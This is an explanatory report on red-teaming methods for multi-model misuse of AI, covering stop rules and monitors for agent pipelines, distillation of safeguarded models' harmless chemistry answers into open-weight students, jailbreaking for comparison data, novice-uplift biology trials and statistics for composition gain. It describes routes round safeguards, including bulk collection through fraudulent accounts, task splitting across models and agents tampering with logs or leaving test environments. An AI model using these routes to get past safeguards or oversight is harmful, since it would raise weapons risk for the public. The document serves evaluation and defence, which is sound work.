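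A stop rule could require staff to halt all runs if an agent connects to an unlisted address, tries to alter logs or scoring, or communicates with another agent through an unplanned channel. Halting only the run that raised the alert would not have been enough at OpenAI, because agents in other runs could reuse findings from that run. Someone outside the evaluation team should decide when to restart. The components of a pipeline are supposed to communicate, so the test plan also has to list the permitted channels for staff to recognize unplanned ones.

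Helpful-only models need a separate monitor. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but the evaluation ran without them. The monitor can watch the whole pipeline and let the simulated attack continue, but halt the pipeline if an agent leaves the test environment.

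## Experiments in which one model's outputs train another

The tests described so far run several models together on one task. An attacker can also use one model to improve another beforehand. The attacker asks a safeguarded model thousands of harmless questions, fine-tunes an open-weight model on the answers (trains it further on them), and later gives the whole harmful task to the open-weight model alone.

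A red team that watches only the final attempt would see one model in use and might record a single-model result. The safeguarded model's developer would have seen only harmless questions, perhaps months earlier. The attacker could also give the trained model to people who had never used the safeguarded one.

Developers call it distillation when a teacher model's outputs are used to train a student model. Most of it is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But Anthropic also accuses three rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns suggest that a determined group can collect answers in bulk from a provider that forbids it, but they aren't evidence of misuse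 for weapons or hacking, because the companies wanted better general-purpose models.

It is less obvious that harmless answers can teach a harmful skill. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from filtered, benign data.

### The chemistry experiment

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this with eight chemical-weapons tasks from earlier research on safety filters. Their students were four open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in helpful-only versions that anyone could download. (The numbers before the B give each model's size in billions of parameters.)

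In most of the experiments, the teacher model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, and the researchers fine-tuned each student model on the answers. They first excluded subjects with an obvious use in weapons so that any improvement would come from harmless material, though a real attacker would have no reason to be so strict.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

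PGR = (fine-tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

Here "weak" is the student's score before training, "fine-tuned" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the score of a capable model with its refusals bypassed. If the student scores 1.0 before training and 1.8 after, and the strong model scores 3.0, the student has gained 0.8 of a possible 2.0, so the PGR is 40%.

Now suppose a newer teacher raises the student's score to 2.4. Measured against the old ceiling of 3.0, the PGR is 1.4 / 2.0, or 70%. If the newer teacher scores 4.5 and that becomes the ceiling, the PGR is only 1.4 / 3.5, or 40%. Both figures are correct, but the first compares the student with a known level of danger, while the second shows how far it still trails the best model.

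A PGR can mislead in other ways. A student that starts at 2.0 and rises to 2.4 also has a PGR of 40% against the ceiling of 3.0, although it gained half as much as the student that rose from 1.0 to 1.8. If the weak and strong scores are nearly equal, a little noise can produce a very large PGR, so Kaunismaa and colleagues dropped any task on which the strong model didn't lead by at least four standard errors. A PGR of 40% also doesn't mean an attacker has a 40% chance of success. Evaluators should publish the three raw scores with the PGR.

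When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training answers and also served as the ceiling, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) across the four students ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. When Claude 4 Opus wrote the answers, Llama 3.3 70B reached 71.1% against the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet ceiling. Within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families, each newer teacher produced a better student. A developer can therefore make an existing open-weight model more dangerous by releasing a more capable model with safeguards, even if the new model never answers a harmful question.

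Llama's gains were mostly smallest on the tasks about making a weapon, as opposed to supporting work such as safe handling. For four of the tasks, the researchers also checked how often the model's answers followed a valid overall route. Training raised that share from 0% to 11% on one task, lowered it from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed it on the other two. With 40 answers per task, 11% is only four or five answers. Training on harmless chemistry seems to have taught the model some dangerous facts and made it forget others, and much of the improvement probably came from better general technique.

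Stricter filters on the teacher didn't prevent the transfer. Kaunismaa and colleagues also collected answers from a Claude system whose filters had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The filters at first blocked 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, a rate that would make the system useless for legitimate chemists. The researchers still obtained 4,035 harmless answers by other means, and Llama's PGR after training on them was 49.0%. The comparable figure for training on answers from an unfiltered Claude model was 47.2%.

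### What the controls rule out

To test whether any extra training would have improved the students, whoever wrote the examples, the researchers also trained each student on questions and answers it had written itself. This is the training counterpart of the single-model decomposition control. The gains were small or negative, so the teacher's answers mattered.

The attacker might also have done as well with public information. Training on 14 million tokens of open chemistry textbooks, more than the 9.7 million tokens of Claude's answers, made Llama 3.3 70B slightly worse (a PGR of −4.6%). Converting the textbooks into questions and answers made little difference (−1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points), so format doesn't explain the result. But the textbooks were written for school and undergraduate students, while Claude had written detailed laboratory procedures. Training on published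 procedures, like the roughly 2,000 the researchers had collected from a chemistry journal to check their grading, would be a harder test of whether an attacker needs a frontier model.

Answer length is a serious confounder, because longer answers scored higher under both grading methods and Claude's answers were longer than Llama's. The researchers estimate that on the most affected task, going from 4,000 to 8,000 characters could produce an apparent gain of 44% of the gap, which is more than the effect they report for Llama. They therefore steered all the models towards answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. They did this in every main experiment except the one on the amount of training data, in which performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples and on others kept improving up to 10,000.

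A student model might also learn Claude's style without learning any chemistry. To check this, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on Claude's answers about other subjects, which had similar length and formatting.

| Subject of the training answers | Average PGR |
|---|---|
| Organic chemistry, synthesis | 33.7% |
| Organic chemistry, other topics | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
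| Inorganic chemistry, synthesis | 7.4% |

If style explained the gains, all five rows would be about equal. Biology is higher than expected partly because one of the eight "chemical" tasks is mostly about a biological weapon. The researchers find the steep drop somewhat promising for defenders, since a developer might need to restrict only the subjects closest to the danger. But those subjects include much of ordinary organic chemistry.

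The training did more than repair the damage that removing a model's refusals can cause. On 20 harmless chemistry tasks, the original Llama scored 0.87, the version without refusals 0.81, and the fine-tuned version 1.41. Fine-tuning therefore raised the score by 0.60, ten times the 0.06 lost when the refusals were removed.

The researchers also tried putting some of Claude's answers into Llama's prompt as worked examples instead of training on them, which resembles the automated decomposition that Jones and colleagues used. The best PGR was 17.5%, with 20 examples, and adding more didn't help. The comparison with training is rough because these runs used slightly different data and no length filter. Still, a red team that only tested combining the models at the time of use could have reported less than half the PGR that training on Claude's answers produced.

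### How much protection the safeguards gave

Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama on openly harmful answers, which they got by jailbreaking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built this dataset the same way as the harmless one in the last experiment on subjects. Training on the harmful data gave a PGR of 50.9%, compared with 33.7% for the harmless data, so an attacker restricted to harmless answers lost about a third of the gain.

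That is an estimate of how much safeguards limit this kind of training, and it is probably a little low. The researchers removed every harmful example that mentioned a substance in the eight test tasks, but an attacker with an unguarded teacher would ask about the substance they wanted. Such an attacker might also skip training and give the whole task to Claude directly, which by definition recovers 100% of the gap. Compared with that, the safeguards reduce what the attacker recovers by about two thirds of the gap.

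Bypassing refusals might have made the teacher's harmful answers worse than those of a true helpful-only model, which would also shrink the measured difference. The researchers think this is unlikely because Claude scored slightly better on harmless tasks with the jailbreak prompt than without it (2.85 against 2.75). An evaluator inside a company could settle the question by using a helpful-only version of the company's own model.

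Restricting attackers to harmless answers also seems to protect less as teacher models improve. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus (71.1%) improved Llama more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The researchers collected the two datasets differently, but the 20-point gap is too wide to attribute to that with much confidence.

### Grading changes the result

The trained Llama's PGR was 61.5% under the existing grading method. The researchers distrusted that method and devised another, under which the PGR was 38.8%.

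The older method is a keyword rubric. Its makers collected good answers from a helpful-only model, listed technical terms and values that often appeared in them, and scored a new answer by how many of these it contained. An answer that mentions all the right terms can therefore score well even if its steps are in an impossible order.

In the new method, anchored comparison, a judge model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) compares each answer with several reference answers on three or four subgoals of the task. Scores run from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references needn't be correct, because they serve only as a fixed point of comparison.

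To test both methods, the researchers had another model insert realistic errors into good answers and counted how many errors lowered the score. They also paid chemical-weapons experts about $20,500 to judge 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks.

| Test | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison | Preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% | not tested |
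| Agreement with experts on the better answer | 75% | 88% | 72% |
| Correlation with how strongly experts preferred it | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

With 120 pairs, the rubric's lead over picking the longer answer is within the margin of error, and the length rule tracked the strength of the experts' preferences better than the rubric did. Many evaluators score open-ended answers against similar checklists. Unless they control for length, their scores may measure little more than how much a model writes.

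A test on published procedures that experts had already checked gave a similar result. On the rubric, the procedures scored roughly 40% of keywords, about the same as untrained Llama and far below Claude's 82%. Anchored comparison ranked them first at 4.6, ahead of Claude at 2.6 and Llama at 0.8. The researchers caution that these research-level problems were harder for models than the weapons tasks, so the test probably exaggerates the rubric's faults.

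Anchored comparison still missed about half of the planted mistakes and caught only 73% of the most obvious ones. It also depends heavily on the judge, since the next-best model caught 34% overall. The 88% agreement comes from comparing two answers directly, whereas the main experiments compared each answer with the references. If training led Llama to add more confident detail, some of it wrong, a judge that misses half the errors would overstate the gain.

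The experts judged text too, and nobody tried any procedure in a laboratory. A single bad step can ruin a synthesis, so a higher score may not bring a novice any closer to a working result. The published margins of error don't account for this or for the choice of tasks. They describe variation between answers to the same eight tasks, so the standard error of 3.6 points on the 33.7% figure is little help in predicting how the method would do on a ninth task.

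### Adding a fine-tuning arm to the evaluation

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before the company decided whether to release it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, removed the model's refusals, and trained it on biology and hacking tasks. They compared it with a helpful-only version of the closed model o3, which represented the most someone could get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting up their requests. The trained gpt-oss fell short of o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests and was at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

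Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. It also makes gpt-oss's marginal contribution look larger than it was. A fine-tuning arm should train every open-weight model in the comparison with equal effort.

For a multi-model test, the arm needs at least these versions of each student, all helpful-only and all scored on the same held-out tasks:

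- the student without further training
- the student trained on its own answers
- the student trained on the best public material the red team can find
- the student trained on harmless answers from the best teacher already available
- the student trained on harmless answers from the model under test

The difference between the last two is the tested model's marginal contribution as a teacher. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' data, Claude 4 Opus is 32 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a teacher for Llama, but only 24 points better than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which reached 47.2% and was already available to attackers. Any teacher released between Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus would reduce the figure further. The red team should also put the best trained student back into the pipelines, since it may be able to fill roles that the untrained one couldn't.

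The budget should limit the number of answers the attacker can collect, the computing they can rent, the training runs they can try, and the expert time they can spend choosing questions. It makes sense to test both a small budget and a large one. Kaunismaa and colleagues needed 5,000 answers and between four and eight rented data-centre processors, far less than the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined. At the average rate in the campaigns that Anthropic reported, about eight accounts would generate 5,000 answers, so a provider can't rely on volume alone to detect the collection. Evaluators should run the provider's monitor on the training questions and record whether it flags them before the dataset is complete.

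Training is also a one-off cost. An attacker using a pipeline pays for the safeguarded model on every attempt, while an attacker with a trained student pays only to run it, however many attempts it makes or people it serves. Evaluators should report the cost of training separately from the cost per attempt.

Evaluators must specify in the test plan which of the teacher's outputs the student may learn from. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that ordinary coding and defensive-security answers may teach a student skills that carry over to attacks. OpenAI has studied how much more cyber capability transfers when the student also gets the teacher's hidden step-by-step reasoning. Cyber is the obvious second domain for these experiments because evaluators can run the student's code instead of relying on a judge's opinion of it.

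Recent defences focus on protecting that hidden reasoning. OpenAI says that automated attacks recovered it 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic claims to have cut the reasoning text that distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. The student models in the chemistry experiment learned from ordinary final answers, which any customer can read. Protecting the reasoning wouldn't have stopped that experiment, although banning accounts might have slowed the collection of answers.

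These models are dangerous to keep, so evaluators should train them on isolated machines and publish neither the weights nor the data. Evaluators can do much of the early work on harmless substitute tasks. On the 20 harmless chemistry tasks, the trained Llama closed about 30% of the gap to Claude, close to the 38.8% it closed on the weapons tasks. This result covers only one student model in one field, so substitute tasks can help evaluators choose between teacher models but can't replace the final test.

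Evaluators can also use the same stand-ins to decide when to repeat the arm. Whenever a new teacher or open-weight student comes out, they could run a small training job on harmless tasks and repeat the full arm if the result beats the previous best by more than the margin of error. They should keep one old student and one old ceiling in every round so that results stay comparable over time, and add a current ceiling. A new open-weight model warrants a retest even if every provider has tightened access since the last round, because an attacker can train it on saved answers.

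## Trials in which people use several models

In the experiments so far, researchers or their software decided what to ask each model and what to do with the answers. In real misuse, the person misusing the models may make those decisions. Automated tests can overestimate what that person would achieve, because a novice may split the task badly, believe a wrong answer, or lack the manual skill to act on a right one. The tests can also underestimate it, because a person can notice that advice isn't working and try another model, a textbook or a video. Trials with people measure the net effect. In two trials from February 2026, participants were given models from several developers.

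### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use several leading models and the web with novices who could use only the web. The novices worked on problems from eight sets relevant to biological weapons risk, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory work to programming projects. They had up to 13 hours for the longest.

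Ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task. For the coding tasks, the researchers used another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, and randomly assigned each of the 47 to one condition, usually for a single task.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of the two groups' odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high.

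Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts without models. The exception was a long virology task in which everyone received the key research paper at the start. Novices without models scored slightly higher on it (58.2% against 53.4%), perhaps because they no longer had to find the right source.

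Models working alone often outscored the people who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% from a single prompt, while novices with models and up to 90 minutes per question scored 25.3%. Automated coding of participants' notes suggests that one reason was difficulty telling which answer was right. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

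Participants were also poor judges of their own success. When those with access to models claimed to be 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. These novices often didn't know when an output met the goal, although the formal model assumes that an attacker does.

People using models did outscore the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that going back and forth with models helps on open-ended problems. But the trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, and a few participants found exam questions posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on what models can do alone.

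The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had models, because there is no placebo for a model, so some may have tried less hard without one. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 to the list when it came out halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Six of the eight sets are also based on the same ten people. Asking them more questions makes the estimate for those ten more precise, but does little to show how much other novices would differ.

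Zhang and colleagues stress that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. But the same automated coding recorded refusals by a model for 22% of participants in the condition without models, so the labels look unreliable. Participants may also have had difficulties they didn't mention.

### Practical work in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants used materials that don't cause disease to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

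The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the web, and 76 to work with the web alone. Those with models could switch among the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or use several at once. The models ran without safety filters. Participants got safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

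The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with models either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that about 19% of participants would complete the core tasks with the web alone and 40% with models. Far fewer did, and at the observed rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

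After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, no benefit remains possible, and a fourfold increase would be surprising. For the whole core sequence, the direct estimate from the pooled model was about 1.3, also with a wide interval. Multiplying 1.4 by itself three times would not be a valid way to estimate that effect.

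The models appeared more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people with models than without completed the step. These comparisons provide much less evidence than 21 independent ones would, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones. Still, a trial with a difficult final goal should measure intermediate steps, because otherwise it may record only failures.

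### Why the results differ

High scores on written questions had led many people to expect more from the laboratory trial. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, one of the trial's organisers notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice has to recognise that something has gone wrong, describe it, and carry out the advice by hand. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

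Lack of manual skill isn't the whole explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND. They focused on one planning step in the DNA task, choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer.

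In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who had models and requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 people whose final attempt used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate in the hands-on part is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% may be too high for a typical novice. Still, in the transcripts, the models' advice was often wrong on a problem that needed no laboratory skill.

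The two trials also use different measures. The 1.4 from the laboratory is a ratio of success rates, while the 4.16 is an odds ratio. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25 in success rates but about 1.8 in odds. That is well below 4.16, so the difference in measures explains only some of the gap.

Each trial provides evidence about a different claim. The computer trial is evidence that novices can get specialist biological knowledge out of models, but it does not establish the limits of what they could do in a laboratory. The scores of models working alone roughly indicate how much more a better user might have obtained on the same questions.

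The laboratory trial is evidence against a very large average effect on these tasks for novices using ordinary chat services in mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since a real attacker could have more practice with AI, better software or more time. The trial was easier than a real project in other ways, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. How much the result matters for biosecurity depends on factors like these, which the trial left out, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also emphasises.

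Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. The researchers infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but better advice in a test of the models may not lead more novices to finish the work.

### What neither trial can say about combining models

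Both trials compared people who had several models with people who had none, and neither included a group with just one model. The difference between the groups therefore combines the benefit of the best model with any extra benefit of having the others.

Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with the web alone and 17% with the web and a portfolio of models. The other models add nothing if novices would also succeed 17% of the time with the web and the best single model, but they add 7 points if that rate would be 10%. A trial that compares only the web and portfolio groups would measure a 12-point uplift in both cases. Comparing the participants with single models working on their own doesn't show how much the other models add, because it removes the person as well as the other models.

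Usage records from the laboratory trial show that OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the tokens, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. These totals don't show whether any participant switched between models, because they could be the same if each participant had used only one.

The trials also provide little evidence about people using a second model because the first refuses, the combination that most concerns designers of multi-model tests. In the laboratory trial, the filters were off. In the computer trial, refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle, if the coding is reliable. Participants in these trials could mostly gain knowledge from a second model or use it to check the first model's answer.

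### A trial with three arms

To measure what combination adds, evaluators need a third arm.

| Arm | What participants can use | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | The web, with AI tools blocked | The baseline |
| Best single model | The web and one model, in as many conversations as they like | The uplift from that model |
| Portfolio | The web, the same model and the others | The extra effect of the other models |

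Each arm should have the same time, pay, budget and training, apart from training in the AI tools themselves. People in the single-model arm must be able to open several conversations, because otherwise the portfolio arm could benefit just from splitting the task. Researchers should choose the single model in a pilot with different people. The model that scores highest by itself may not be the one novices use best, and a poor choice would inflate the apparent gain from combining models.

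*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model versions and checking whether people in the control group use AI anyway. Both are harder in long trials. The laboratory trial added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 while it was running, and four of its 76 web-only participants later admitted to using AI occasionally.

Researchers can hide from participants whether they have one model or several, though not whether they have one at all. The software could offer three unnamed assistants, which would be three different models in the portfolio arm and three copies of the same model in the single-model arm. Participants might guess which arm they are in from the style of the answers. They also couldn't use what they already know about each model's strengths, so this design would suit a test of cross-checking better than a test of a skilled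 attacker.

To test how people get around refusals, researchers could set the safeguarded model to refuse requests about a harmless subject and also give participants a weaker model without that restriction. Participants would then face the same choice as an attacker without learning anything dangerous.

### How many people it takes

Suppose 30% of people succeed with the best single model and 45% with the portfolio. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which is called 80% power. They also want at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which is called 5% significance. The standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

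n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The products in the second bracket measure the chance variation expected in each arm. Three arms of 160 make 480 people, about three times as many as in the laboratory trial.

The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks, because the calculation divides by the square of the difference.

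| Success with best single model | Success with portfolio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 160 |
| 35% | 45% | 370 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,530 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

The last row is close to the conditions in the laboratory trial, where detecting even a doubling of the success rate would take 430 people per arm. Choosing tasks that a reasonable share of novices can finish is therefore as important as recruiting more novices.

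Dropouts also increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of participants leave and the analysis counts them as failures, success rates of 30% and 45% fall to 24% and 36%, and each arm needs about 225 people. *Principles and Guidelines* also sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the original 160 people per arm to about 270.

The web arm can be smaller if the gap between it and the single-model arm is likely to be large. If 15% of people succeed with the web alone and 30% succeed with a single model, a web arm of 80 people would still give nearly 80% power to detect the difference. This would reduce the total from 480 people to 400.

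*Beyond Access* (2026), an education study, is a precedent for using three arms. It assigned 50 statistics students to no model, unrestricted use or guided use, and analysed the 37 who took part in enough of the course. With 12 or 13 people per arm, a trial that recorded only success or failure could not reliably detect a difference much smaller than that between success rates of 25% and 75%. A guided arm would still be useful in misuse trials. Teaching a fourth group a good method of combining models would help show whether a small gain reflects the models or the participants' inexperience with them.

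Pay alone makes a large laboratory version expensive. Paying 480 people for 156 hours each, as in the laboratory trial, would cost about $2.1 million at $28 an hour, the lower of the two rates that Zhang and colleagues paid. A computer-based trial with the same number of people working ten hours each would cost about $134,000.

### Cheaper substitutes

In a crossover design, each person does some tasks with one model and others with the portfolio. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation due to differences in ability. If success on one task has a correlation of 0.5 with success on the next, 80 people doing one task under each condition would give about the same precision as 320 people split between two separate arms. With no correlation, the crossover design would need 160 people for the same precision.

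Ten participants in the computer trial alternated, which is a small example of this design. Its main weakness is that people can't unlearn what they found out earlier. Someone who discovers through the portfolio that one model is unreliable will treat that model differently afterwards. Researchers should randomise the order and use separate tasks of similar difficulty. The design suits questions that take an hour or two much better than an eight-week laboratory project, in which learning is part of the outcome.

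Analyzing logs takes even less extra work, because many trials already collect them. Researchers can use them to measure how often people switch models, whether they switch after a refusal or a bad answer, and whether they give one model's work to another. These patterns could help researchers build automated pipelines that behave more like real users.

Researchers can't measure composition gain from logs alone, because people choose when to switch models. Someone who is stuck is more likely to try a second model, so switching could be correlated with failure even when it helps. To avoid this problem, researchers could randomly assign each question to offer either one model or several. They could then estimate what the extra models add by comparing success on the two sets of questions. This would cost little more than the original trial.

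## Telling the effect of combination from the effect of the strongest model

To find out whether combining models helped an attacker, evaluators have to compare the pipeline with what the same attacker could have done using fewer models. Let v(S) be the success rate that the attacker can reach with the models in a set S, at a fixed budget, scaffold and level of skill. The attacker always has web search, so v(∅), the value for the empty set, is the success rate with web search alone. Composition gain is then:

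composition gain = v(all models) − the largest v(one model)

A red team can only establish a lower bound on v, because it may never find the attacker's best strategy. If it underestimates v by more for single models than for pipelines, the measured gain from combining models will be too large.

### Estimating the gain

In Jones and colleagues' vulnerable-code experiment, Llama 2 70B paired with Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 42.7% of cases. The better option for an attacker limited to one model was Llama with the task split, which succeeded in 3.3%, so the gain from combining models is 39.4 percentage points. The published standard errors combine to about 3.1 points (√(2.9² + 1.0²)), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33 to 45 points.

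For Mixtral paired with Opus, the gain is 31.3 − 25.3 = 6.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.7. The 95% interval runs from −1 to 13, so the gain is not distinguishable from zero. Mixtral scored lower, at 16.3%, when it split the task by itself. A tester who used only that control would have reported a gain of 15 points and taken it as clear evidence that combining the models helped.

These standard errors treat the two success rates as if they came from separate sets of tasks, but both conditions used the same 300 cases. Comparing them case by case would be better. Mixtral alone succeeded on 76 cases and the pair on 94. Suppose 60 cases were successes for both, leaving 34 that only the pair solved and 16 that only Mixtral solved. The standard error of the difference would then be:

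√(34 + 16 − 18²/300) / 300 ≈ 2.3 points

The interval would run from about 1 to 11, so the same totals would support a small but real gain. If only 24 cases were successes for both, which is about the number expected by chance, the standard error would again be 3.7. The published totals don't show how many cases were successes for both.

A paired bootstrap can account for this overlap and for the three cases that share each programming question. The evaluator draws 100 questions at random, allowing repeats, and includes all three cases under both conditions each time a question is drawn. They compute the gain, repeat the draw and calculation several thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the gains.

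The 39.4 points also depend on leaving Mixtral out of the attacker's portfolio. An attacker with Mixtral could reach 25.3% using that model alone and one prompt. If the portfolio holds all five weak models and Opus, the best pipeline is Mistral 7B with Opus at 49.7%, and the gain over Mixtral alone is 49.7 − 25.3 = 24.4 points. Pairing Opus with Llama produced the largest jump partly because Llama did so poorly on the task alone.

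### Trying each model in turn

An attacker with two models doesn't have to combine them. They can give the whole task to one model and, if it fails, to the other. If the models succeed with probabilities p and q, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

A pipeline that doesn't exceed this rate adds nothing beyond access to both models. The formula makes no difference for the two pairs above, because Opus never succeeded alone.

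The comparison with separate attempts matters more in the hacking-script experiment. Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku each achieved at best 10.8% alone and 17.7% together, an apparent gain of 6.9 points. But trying each in turn would succeed 1 − 0.892² = 20.4% of the time, with about the same number of calls (six instead of five). The 2.7-point difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that this pipeline beats two separate attempts. Mixtral with Opus does better on the same test, reaching 21.5% against 12.1% for separate attempts, although that lead is only about two standard errors.

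Models' failures are rarely independent. The success rate from trying each model in turn stays at 10.8% if both solve the same tasks and rises to 21.6% if they solve entirely different ones. Evaluators can measure the actual rate from existing runs by counting the tasks that at least one model solved alone.

The attacker could also try the same model again. Each vulnerable-code pipeline used two calls, so a fair comparison would be two separate attempts with Mixtral alone. Mixtral reached 31.3% with Opus, and it would match that alone if the second attempt succeeded in just 8% of the cases where the first failed. If the attempts were independent, Mixtral alone would reach 44%. Two attempts with Llama 2 70B alone would reach only about 4%, so repetition can't explain Llama's gain.

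All of this assumes that the attacker can recognise success, which is easier with code than with biology. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) compares ways of combining different models' answers on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Even strong methods scored well below an oracle, a hypothetical judge who picks the right answer whenever any model gives it. The formula describes an attacker with an oracle. For other attackers, evaluators should give the pipeline and the separate attempts the same way of checking answers, such as a vote, a judge model or the person's own opinion.

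### Does mixing models beat sampling the best one again?

Research on ordinary tasks, where refusals play no part, gives some idea of how much gain to expect from combining models. *PACE* includes 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times and take a vote. Most of those 53 advantages were within the noise even against a single attempt. In one study it covers, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over five answers 74.7%.

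Many of those systems ran several copies of one model. Tests that combined different models have produced conflicting results. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), several models answer a question and another model merges their answers. The paper reports that merging answers from different models consistently worked better than merging repeated answers from one model.

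*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. The best of the six models scored 53.1 alone. Merging answers from all six raised this to 59.1, but merging six answers from the best model raised it to 65.7. Li and colleagues suspect that the original paper used a weaker model as its single-model baseline, in which case the gain it reported was over a poorly chosen baseline.

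When two models score almost the same alone, the choice of which to treat as the best single model can still reverse the result. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4% alone and Qwen2 7B scored 66.2%. Merging three answers from each gave 70.7%, compared with 71.3% for six Llama answers and 69.0% for six Qwen answers. A tester would have reported a gain of 1.7 points with Qwen as the best single model, but a loss of 0.5 with Llama. Qwen merged the answers in every case, so the all-Llama version was not strictly a single-model control.

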